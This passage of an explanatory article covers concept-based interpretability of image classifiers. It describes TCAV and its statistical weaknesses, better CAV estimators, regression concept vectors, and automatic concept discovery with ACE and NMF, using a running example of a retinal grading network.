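# Automatic discovery of human-interpretable concepts in neural networks, and the part people play in it

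## What a concept inside a neural network is

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains trained neural networks in terms people already use, such as stripes in a photograph or a type of lesion in a medical scan. Researchers want to know which of these properties a network detects and which influence its answers. People either name the properties and test for them, or interpret candidates that an algorithm finds in the network.

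For example, a neural network can grade a photograph of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that threatens sight but is treatable. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors assign the same grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the walls of blood vessels, or scars from laser treatment. Different signs matter at different grades. A doctor working with the network wants to know whether it relies on these signs too. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) investigated this for one such network in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with a medical expert judging the results.

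### From pixels to activations

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values of the scan, each later layer takes in the numbers the previous layer produced, and the last layer produces a score for each grade. Each layer consists of neurons, which multiply their inputs by weights learned in training, add up the products and usually pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation of a layer is the list of numbers it produces for one input. For a layer with m neurons, this list is a point in an m-dimensional space, called the activation space. If x is the scan, f(x) is its activation at some layer, and h is the function that the remaining layers compute for one grade, then the score for that grade is h(f(x)).

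Pixels and activations mean little to the doctor. A microaneurysm covers different pixels in different scans, and a dark red pixel may belong to a lesion, a healthy vessel or a shadow. The activations are a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from the network's vector space, whose axes are pixels and activations, to a person's vector space, whose axes are an unknown set of concepts. They expect any such function to be imperfect and to leave out some human concepts.

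Researchers used to explain image classifiers mostly with saliency maps, which mark each pixel by how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in that pixel. A saliency map shows where the network is sensitive in one picture, but the viewer has to guess which property of that place matters and whether it matters in other pictures. To test how well people guess, Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with captions printed in them, removed the captions to see whether each classifier had relied on the picture or the words, and showed saliency maps to 50 online workers. The workers got the right answer from the maps 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered only two classifiers and two kinds of map, so it doesn't show that every saliency method fails, but it does show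 that a plausible map can easily mislead people.

### Why a direction and not a neuron

In most of this research, a concept is a property that people can recognize across many inputs, such as a texture, an object part or a clinical sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept more broadly as any distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. The broader definition matters when an algorithm searches for concepts, because it may find something that the network uses consistently but that people have no word for.

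The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron or a filter, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the best-known method for doing this, network dissection. The method uses images in which people have outlined, say, every head, and measures how much the outlines overlap with the regions where a filter is active. A large overlap counts as evidence that the filter represents heads. Later work covered in the survey found that a weighted combination of filters represents a concept better than any single filter does.

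Single neurons fall short for other reasons as well. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to a person. The problem varies between networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier whose early layers contain many neurons that clearly detect curves, but reports that neurons with such clear meanings seem rare in large language models. In some layers, the individual neuron is also an arbitrary unit. If no nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, one could rotate the whole activation space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, which would change the neurons' values without changing the network's behavior.

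A concept can be represented as a direction in activation space, which assigns a weight to each neuron. The strength of the concept in an input is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, which is the projection of the activation vector onto that direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the concept direction weights them 0.8 and −0.6. An image with activations 5 and 0 scores 4 on the concept, while an image with activations 6 and 8 scores 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. The first neuron is more active for the second image, so ranking the images by that neuron alone would put them in the wrong order. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

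Researchers can also shift an activation a little along the direction and see whether the score for a class rises. TCAV, the test that Kim and colleagues built, relies on this step. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress that evidence that a concept can be read from an activation does not establish that later layers use it. The doctor is asking whether the network uses the concept, and a network could contain clearly readable information about laser scars without using it to grade.

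### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

This work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak version covers only some. Elhage and colleagues, who popularized the term in machine learning, argue that directions are the natural format because most of a network's computation is weighted sums.

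An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so a layer with m dimensions can keep at most m concepts completely separate. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that an active concept also registers faintly on the directions of others.

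Superposition can be useful despite the errors it causes, as an example in two dimensions shows. Three concept directions can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each has a projection of −0.5 on each of the other two. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns them into 1, 0 and 0, so two dimensions represent three concepts without error. If the first two concepts occur together, each with strength 1, their readings are 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore useful when concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most pictures.

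Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial concepts into 5 numbers and then restore all 20. A purely linear network kept the 5 most important concepts and dropped the rest. When the network had the zeroing function at the end and the concepts were seldom present, it stored more than 5, at first by placing pairs in exactly opposite directions. The researchers warned that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

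The evidence for superposition in real networks is still indirect. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, which describes each patch of an image with 768 numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. With 32,000 directions available and 8 used for each patch, it accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the activations. This fits superposition well, but the researchers chose the figure of 32,000 beforehand, so it doesn't show how many concepts DINOv2 has. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can return interpretable directions even without superposition, and that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with more neurons than they need.

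The linear representation hypothesis has exceptions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues lists spirals and concentric shells among the other shapes that researchers have found. These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis. The weak version survives only because a claim about "some" concepts is almost impossible to refute, so Lee, Canby and colleagues want every claim tied to a particular network, layer, concept and set of data. Few papers do this. They found 447 new papers using the term in 2025 alone, and many of those they classify use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it.

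For images, the most troubling exceptions are concepts that look different in different settings. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied 46 vision networks. They paired pictures of two things with similar pictures of three, subtracted one activation from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, the differences aligned more than chance would predict in every network. The direction carried over from one kind of picture to another in only 46.9 per cent of comparisons, and the direction for the change from dry to wet did so in 18.3 per cent. Networks trained to match images with text did better, but the agreement could still be weak. In one of them, the alignment averaged 0.51 among pictures of dots but 0.11 between dots and fingers, where 1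 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A hospital that learns a direction for microaneurysms from one type of camera would do well to check it on another.

Fel and colleagues go further and suggest that concepts in DINOv2 may be regions rather than directions. On their account, the network places an image patch by its closeness to a few typical cases, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures, and adds these placements together. Because a region has edges, pushing an activation further along a line would eventually stop making it more rabbit-like. They offer this as a hypothesis with some geometric evidence, and their own catalogue of concepts still consists of directions. Most of the field also uses directions, because they are easy to compute with and often good enough.

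### Two routes, and the people on both

In the first route, people supply the concept. An expert collects examples, such as retinal scans with and without microaneurysms, and a simple classifier trained on the network's activations for these examples yields the direction. For some everyday concepts, Kim and colleagues got usable results from 30 pictures found with a search engine. In specialist fields, people usually have to label the examples by hand. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) call this a main drawback in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, because such labelling is often too costly or impossible.

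The other weakness is that people find only what they think to ask about, in the terms they choose. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a labelled concept from activations, to tell white discs from black ones, but the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network had already encoded the information in linear form, but the first labels did not match it.

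In the second route, concept discovery, an algorithm groups or decomposes activations and returns candidate concepts that nobody specified. Barez and colleagues consider discovery more useful when the concern is unforeseen failures, and predefined concepts suitable when the relevant concepts are known. Some methods combine the two routes. Yeh and colleagues describe a tool that displays directions in activation space while a user rotates them, stops at one that looks meaningful and labels it.

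Only the search is automatic, and people make decisions before and after it. They choose the data, which limits the concepts that can be found. Fel and colleagues fitted their directions to 1.4 million everyday photographs, which could hardly have revealed a sign that appears only in retinal scans. The choice of layer matters too. Kim and colleagues could detect colours reliably at every depth of an image classifier, but their detection of objects and people improved towards the later layers. People also set the number of concepts. If superposition holds, the number of neurons doesn't limit how many there can be, and an analyst who asks for 50 concepts will get a different account of the same network from one who asks for 32,000.

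The discovered concepts come without names. An algorithm that clusters pieces of images returns groups of similar-looking pieces, and a person has to inspect them to say what they are, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter note. Software can propose names, but the obvious name may be wrong. Fel and colleagues found that some of the directions in DINOv2 that matter for classifying images are active everywhere in a picture except on a particular object. Someone who saw only the active patches might well name such a direction "background" and miss that its activity depends on the object being present elsewhere in the picture.

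The last step is to decide what to do. Suppose a search of the retinal network finds a direction that tracks the make of the camera and raises the grade. The clinic that treated the sicker patients may happen to have used that make, or that make may show early lesions better. Someone who knows the disease and the clinics has to find out which, then decide whether to retrain the network or keep using it.

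## Testing a concept that an expert supplies

Suppose the doctor in the retinal example wants to know whether microaneurysms make the network more likely to predict grade 1, the mildest grade with disease. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures this as a number between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues designed it for people with little or no training in machine learning, and it works on a trained network without retraining it. The concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned.

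### From example images to a score

The doctor collects one set of scans that show microaneurysms and another set of counterexamples, usually random images. She runs both sets through the network and records each image's activation f(x) at one layer.

She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier learns a list of weights w, one for each neuron, and a constant b, so that w · f(x) + b is positive for most of the concept images and negative for most of the others. (The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products.) The points where w · f(x) + b is zero form a flat boundary in activation space. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector v that is at right angles to this boundary and points to the side of the concept images. It is w rescaled to length 1.

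If the classifier also does well on images held out of its training, the layer contains readable information about microaneurysms. The next step tests whether the later layers respond to it. For each image in the class, the doctor computes how fast the class score h would change if the activation moved a tiny step ε along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ∇h(f(x)) is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the class score changes with each neuron. S(x) is the directional derivative of the class score along the CAV. When it is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score for the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which this happens:

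TCAV score = (images in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all images in the class)

Say the layer has two neurons, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the class contains five scans.

| Scan | Gradient | Product with the CAV | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |

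Four of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for almost every image, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score around 0.5 means it has no consistent influence.

Kim and colleagues checked the method on their networks trained on captioned pictures, and the TCAV scores closely matched what they had found by removing the captions. On widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also showed that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognize gender. For the retinal network, the scores agreed with medical knowledge at some grades but not at others.

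### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes. If S(x) for the third scan were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.8, although the average derivative would fall from 0.42 to −3.54. The score would also be 0.8 if all five derivatives were a million times smaller, even though the concept would then have practically no effect on the grade. A doctor who sees 0.9 for microaneurysms and 0.7 for laser scars can therefore conclude only that the direction of influence is more uniform across scans for microaneurysms, not that microaneurysms matter more.

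Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the magnitudes instead, but preferred a fraction because it is easy to interpret. The size of the average derivative depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to compare between layers.

A derivative also describes only a very small step. A network that already strongly predicts grade 4 may barely respond to slightly more laser scarring, yet its prediction might change if the scars were removed. TCAV would not detect this, so the doctor would have to edit the scan or the activation to find out.

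### Chance findings

Any two sets of images yield a CAV. If the doctor split a pile of random scans in two and labeled one half "microaneurysms", the classifier would still draw a boundary and the procedure would still return a score. That score could easily be extreme, because when the gradients of a class all point in roughly the same direction, almost any vector has a positive dot product with nearly all of them or with nearly none.

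Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random counterexamples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected of a meaningless direction. The test removed the concept "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras in one layer of an image classifier. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on random images, so they don't have to assume that the neutral value is exactly 0.5.

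This test is easy to pass. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs lies about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and is highly significant, even though it does not indicate a strong influence. The runs also share the same concept images. If all the scans with microaneurysms came from one clinic, anything peculiar to that clinic would affect every run.

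A doctor will usually want to test more than one sign, and each test raises the chance of a false finding. If 20 irrelevant concepts are tested independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Testing each concept at several layers and for several classes multiplies the number of tests. Twenty concepts at five layers for five grades make 500 tests, of which about 25 would pass by chance if no concept mattered.

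The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 concepts, each test must be significant at 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false finding falls just below 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues applied this correction with a divisor of 2, which is far too lenient for a list of 20. Under the full correction, however, weak but real influences may no longer pass.

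*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) borrows a less strict correction than Bonferroni from genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. It accepts every concept up to the last one that meets its threshold. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the other sixteen are above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts only the first concept. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts three, because 0.007 is below the third threshold of 0.0075 and 0.03 is above the fourth, 0.01.

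When Janik and Sankaran combined this procedure with the TCAV score, some directions had a positive derivative for every image in the class, which made the p-values degenerate. They switched to the standard deviation of the derivatives across images, which depends on magnitude. They also replaced the separate randomization tests with a local false discovery rate, which estimates what irrelevant directions look like from the bulk of the candidates and flags the candidates in the tails. They tested 500 random directions in a simulation with three classes of points in a square, and the flagged directions fitted the boundaries between the classes. The method assumes that most candidates are irrelevant, which is reasonable for random directions. But a doctor picks signs she expects to matter, so Benjamini-Hochberg suits her list better.

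### How much the score depends on the sample

The significance test uses repeated runs because a different batch of random images gives a different CAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text were consistent with this result.

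The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, stopped falling after a while in most of their experiments, however many random images they added. They attribute this to images whose derivative is close to zero. Even a more precise CAV varies slightly between runs, which is enough to flip the derivative's sign for such an image and change its vote from 0 to 1. If a class has many of these images, the score can keep changing between runs. An analyst might get 0.7 one day and 0.5 the next for a borderline concept, which is when a doctor most needs a reliable answer.

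They recommend putting all the random images into one large run when the CAV's direction needs to be stable, for instance to remove a concept from a network. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the same images among many smaller runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is then inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second half of this advice. They trace the instability to the abrupt jump from 0 to 1 and replace that jump with a gradual change. They train a single CAV on all the images, estimate the standard deviation τ that each image's derivative would have across repeated samples, and give the image the vote Φ(S(x)/τ). Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value, so a derivative of zero counts as one half, and a derivative that is large compared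 with τ counts as almost 1 if positive and almost 0 if negative. If the derivatives are normally distributed, the vote equals the probability that the true derivative is positive. In the example with five scans, the average vote is 0.83 when τ is 0.2 for every scan and 0.66 when τ is 1. The ordinary score is 0.8 in both cases, so it does not show that the second result is much less certain.

Schnoor and colleagues also prove that a gentler version of the curve gives the same average as splitting the images among several runs, with no larger variance, if the CAVs are normally distributed and their covariance is known. This narrows the disagreement, because splitting helps when analysts count signs but is unnecessary when they replace the sharp count with the gentler curve. Neither approach measures how much a concept matters, since a tiny effect still gets a vote close to 1 if it is measured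 very precisely.

### Finding a better vector

The classifier's weights may also be the wrong vector to use. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier chooses the weights that best separate the two sets, and that these weights also cancel out unrelated variation. Suppose that microaneurysms raise the first of two neurons by 1 and leave the second unchanged, while the brightness of the scan, which is unrelated to the concept, raises both equally. A good classifier subtracts the second neuron from the first to remove the effect of brightness, so its weights are roughly (1, −1), but the concept changes activations along (1, 0). For an image with gradient (1, 2), the derivative is 1 along the concept's true direction and −1 along the classifier's weights. TCAV would therefore count the concept as lowering the class score when it raises it.

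Pahde and colleagues propose subtracting the average activation of the counterexamples from that of the concept images. In this example brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0). They tested the idea on images to which they had added concepts, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could compute the true direction by subtraction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's direction was, even though the classifier separated the images better. High classifier accuracy is therefore evidence that a layer contains the concept, but not that the CAV points in the concept's direction.

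More recent work has largely moved towards this estimator. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stable CAVs and cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over training a classifier. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses an equivalent formula based on covariance, because rescaling the neurons doesn't distort it. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the images instead of the average of the counterexamples. This changes the vector's length but not its direction, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) confirms that the two versions classify equally well. The difference of averages can still include differences unrelated to the concept. If the scans with microaneurysms are brighter on average, for example, brightness becomes part of the CAV.

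### Properties that come in degrees

TCAV treats a concept as present or absent, but many clinical signs are measurements. Pathologists who grade breast cancer look at how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, and any cut-off between "large" and "not large" would be arbitrary. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace TCAV's classifier with a linear regression. They measure a property of each image, such as the average area of the nuclei, and then find the vector v for which v · f(x) best fits these measurements by least squares. This regression concept vector points in the direction in which the measured property grows fastest. The directional derivative then shows, as before, whether larger nuclei increase the network's score for "tumour".

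They summarize the derivatives in a different way, with the score

Br = R² × (μ/σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives and R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. A property that the layer barely encodes has a low R² and so a Br near zero, however consistent its derivatives are. In the example with five scans, μ is 0.42 and σ about 0.34, so an R² of 0.8 would give a Br of about 1.0. Graziani and colleagues finally divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that the most relevant property gets 1 or −1.

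They applied this to a network that labels small patches of lymph-node tissue as tumorous or not. They used 300 patches of breast tissue in which people had already outlined the nuclei. Contrast, which measures local differences in brightness inside the nuclei, pushed the network towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. This fits the grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. Texture correlation, roughly how well a pixel's brightness predicts that of its neighbour, pushed the network strongly away from "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1.

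The comparison was most useful for a property that the network had not learned. The regression for the Euler coefficient, which depends on the number of holes in a shape, was so unstable that its vectors may have been random. The t-test on the TCAV scores still gave a p-value of 0.01, whereas the test on Br gave 1.0. Including R² clearly helps here, and ordinary TCAV could sensibly include the classifier's accuracy in the same way. Graziani and colleagues also present Br as a remedy for TCAV's neglect of magnitude, but it is less successful at this. If every derivative were a thousand times smaller, μ and σ would shrink by the same factor and Br would stay the same. Br measures how consistent an influence is relative to its average, so the size of the effect still has to come from the derivatives.

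### What else a CAV can represent

More images and better estimators reduce noise, but a stable CAV can still represent something other than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways this happens, using ordinary photographs and a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain simple shapes with known colours and textures. Because they had defined the Elements classes themselves, they knew which properties a correct network had to use.

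CAVs for the same concept from different layers don't represent quite the same thing. If they did, adding the earlier CAV to the activation at its layer and computing forward to the later layer would have the same effect as adding the later CAV there. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this can hold for every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that is periodic in the direction of the earlier CAV, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In their experiments, even a vector optimized to match the earlier CAV did not match it perfectly.

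A concept's score can depend on the layer tested. In a network trained on everyday photographs, classifiers could detect stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy at every layer tested. Tests at one late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while tests at earlier layers suggested no influence. Complete disagreement was rare, but for 14 per cent of the combinations of concept and class in this network, and 23 per cent in Elements, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction of influence from the rest. An analyst who tests a single layer would miss such disagreements, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

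Concepts can also be entangled, meaning that the CAV for one concept also responds to another. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", which is defined by stripes and shape alone. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour. This shows that the network doesn't need red, but red may still have some influence, because in this dataset it is evidence for a triangle and could slightly change the network's output without changing any classification. The TCAV score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. Signs of disease often occur together, so the same ambiguity is likely in medicine. A table of the similarities between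 all the CAVs at least shows which concepts are at risk of entanglement.

The position of a concept in the example images also affects the CAV. If most of the images show stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. In convolutional networks, whose activations keep the layout of the image, plotting the size of the CAV's entries at each location shows this. Nicolson and colleagues also used the effect to test a network that had to detect striped triangles on the left. CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. Doctors could check in the same way whether a network responds to a sign only in one part of the eye.

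### The skin-lesion case

Nicolson and colleagues then tried all this on a network they trained to recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. Its area under the curve was 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concepts came from a second dataset in which experts had labelled 12 clinical signs, such as regular and irregular streaks or blood vessels. They added rulers, dark corners and dark borders as spurious concepts, which might predict the label in the training data but should not drive the diagnosis. They trained 30 CAVs per concept, each using 70 example images.

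With random images as counterexamples, the classifiers for the medical signs were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. The researchers then used images in which experts had marked the sign as absent, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. However, the CAV for regular blood vessels was now more similar to the CAV for irregular blood vessels, its opposite, than to any other. This did not happen with random counterexamples. It probably happened here because both concepts had the same counterexamples, lesions without visible vessels. If so, both CAVs partly represented the presence of vessels and captured little of their regularity, which is what matters for the diagnosis.

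Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores agreed across layers and the irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who had checked only the scores and their significance would have reported that the network uses these signs as a doctor would.

It is unclear why the medical CAVs were so poor. The network may not represent these signs linearly, or 70 images may be too few for something as subtle as an irregular streak. If the problem is too few images, a relative CAV, which Kim and colleagues propose for related concepts, might help. It would separate regular from irregular vessels directly, without a third set of images, but Nicolson and colleagues did not try it.

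The spurious concepts were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent, probably because a ruler or a black corner is visually simple. Even so, the scores gave only weak evidence that dark corners influence the network. The scores at one layer indicated that rulers make a melanoma diagnosis more likely, and those at another layer indicated the opposite. The classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one layer over the other.

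## Finding concepts by grouping image regions and factorizing activations

TCAV requires people to supply the concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that instead groups image regions that the network represents similarly and leaves people to interpret the groups.

Ghorbani and colleagues thought "concept" was hard to define precisely, so they set three requirements instead. First, each example of a concept should be meaningful by itself, like a patch of striped fur rather than a single pixel, and different people should see a similar meaning in it. Second, the examples should be coherent, meaning they look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts. Third, the concept should be important, meaning the network needs it to predict the class correctly.

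### Clustering pieces of images

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They picked 100 classes at random and took 50 training images from each. For every class, ACE goes through five steps:

1. It cuts each image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects, their parts and their textures.
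2. It fills the area around each segment with grey, resizes the result to the network's input size and records the activation at a late layer.
3. It groups the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle.
4. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and removes the rest as outliers. It also removes clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
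5. It computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with the segments as the concept images, and ranks the clusters by this score.

The fourth step discards most of the segments. Fifty images with 145 segments each give about 7,250, and ACE keeps at most 1,000. This makes the clusters more uniform, but in medicine the outliers may be what matters. If a lesion appears in three scans out of 50, ACE would probably discard its cluster, even if the lesion determines the grade in those three scans. ACE could also miss small signs such as microaneurysms. Segments at the finest level cover 1/80 of the image on average, so a microaneurysm would share its segment with a much larger area of healthy tissue.

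### What the tests of ACE measured

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether concepts were coherent by showing 30 people six images at a time and asking which one did not belong. On average, participants answered 14.9 out of 15 questions correctly (99 per cent) for ACE's concepts and 14.6 (97 per cent) for hand-labelled concepts. The test was too easy to show that either kind of concept is better. ACE also had an advantage because its examples come from a single class and lie closest to the centre of their cluster.

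In a second test, 30 participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56 per cent of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both answers are sensible, but a network that detects faces would fail on different photographs from one that detects people.

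Neither test involves the network's decisions, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts' importance separately on 1,000 new images from the same classes. When they removed the five highest-ranked concepts, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right. It reached about 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they showed it only those five concepts. They also pasted examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognized more than 80 per cent of these collages.

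The removal results probably overstate the concepts' effect. Yeh and colleagues point out that masking parts of an image can produce one unlike any in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Removing a concept that covers half the image also does more damage than removing a small one, regardless of how much the network relies on either. The collages are better evidence, since blank space and scrambled parts should make recognition harder.

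In the best-known finding, players' jerseys ranked above the ball for the class "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they examined, and the network also classified collages of jerseys as "basketball". A TCAV score measures how consistently a concept influences the prediction, not how strongly, so the ranking doesn't show that the ball has a smaller effect, let alone that the network ignores it. ACE also can't determine whether the jersey is a spurious concept, because that depends on the task. Jerseys are useful for sorting sports photographs but not for finding a ball on an empty court.

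### Splitting activations into parts that add up

Clustering puts every segment into exactly one group, but a patch of retina can contain both a laser scar and a blood vessel. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a method that represents each patch as a sum of concepts instead. A convolutional network produces a separate list of activations for each position on a grid over the image. ICE treats each list as the description of one patch, so it doesn't need to cut the image into segments.

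ICE writes all the lists underneath each other as a table V, with one row for each patch and one column for each neuron. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then approximates this table as a product:

V = SP + U

Each row of P is a concept direction, each row of S gives the strengths of the concepts in one patch, and U is what remains unexplained. The goal of NMF is to minimize the sum of the squared entries of U while keeping negative numbers out of S and P. The algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between improving S with P fixed and improving P with S fixed.

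Suppose a layer has three neurons and three patches have the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). Two concepts, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), reproduce them exactly:

| Patch | Activation | Strength of (1, 0, 1) | Strength of (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scar only | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Vessel only | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Scar and vessel | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 3 |

The labels in the first column come from a person who has looked at the patches. NMF only finds that the first and third neurons rise together and that the second varies separately.

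With two clusters, k-means would group the second patch with the third, because they are closest, and return the centres (2, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 1). The second centre contains some scar, although one of its two members has none. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, gives roughly (−0.47, 0.75, −0.47) as its first direction. This means something like "more vessel and less scar than average", which summarizes the data efficiently but is awkward as a concept. NMF avoids such results because its concepts can add to one another but not cancel out.

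*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats concept extraction as dictionary learning, the search for a set of directions whose weighted sums reproduce the data. In this framing, the three methods differ only in their restrictions. K-means allows each activation a single direction with a weight of 1, PCA requires the directions to be at right angles, and NMF forbids negative numbers.

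NMF finds the right concepts in this example because one patch contains only a scar and another only a vessel. If the data consisted of the mixtures (2, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 1), the concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) would still fit perfectly, but so would the two patches themselves, and NMF would have no criterion for choosing between these two answers. Signs that nearly always occur together in patients could therefore come out as one mixed concept.

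### From concepts back to the prediction

Since SP has the same form as the original activations, researchers can feed it into the rest of the network and see whether the prediction changes. ACE has no comparable check, because it discards segments and cannot turn its clusters back into activations.

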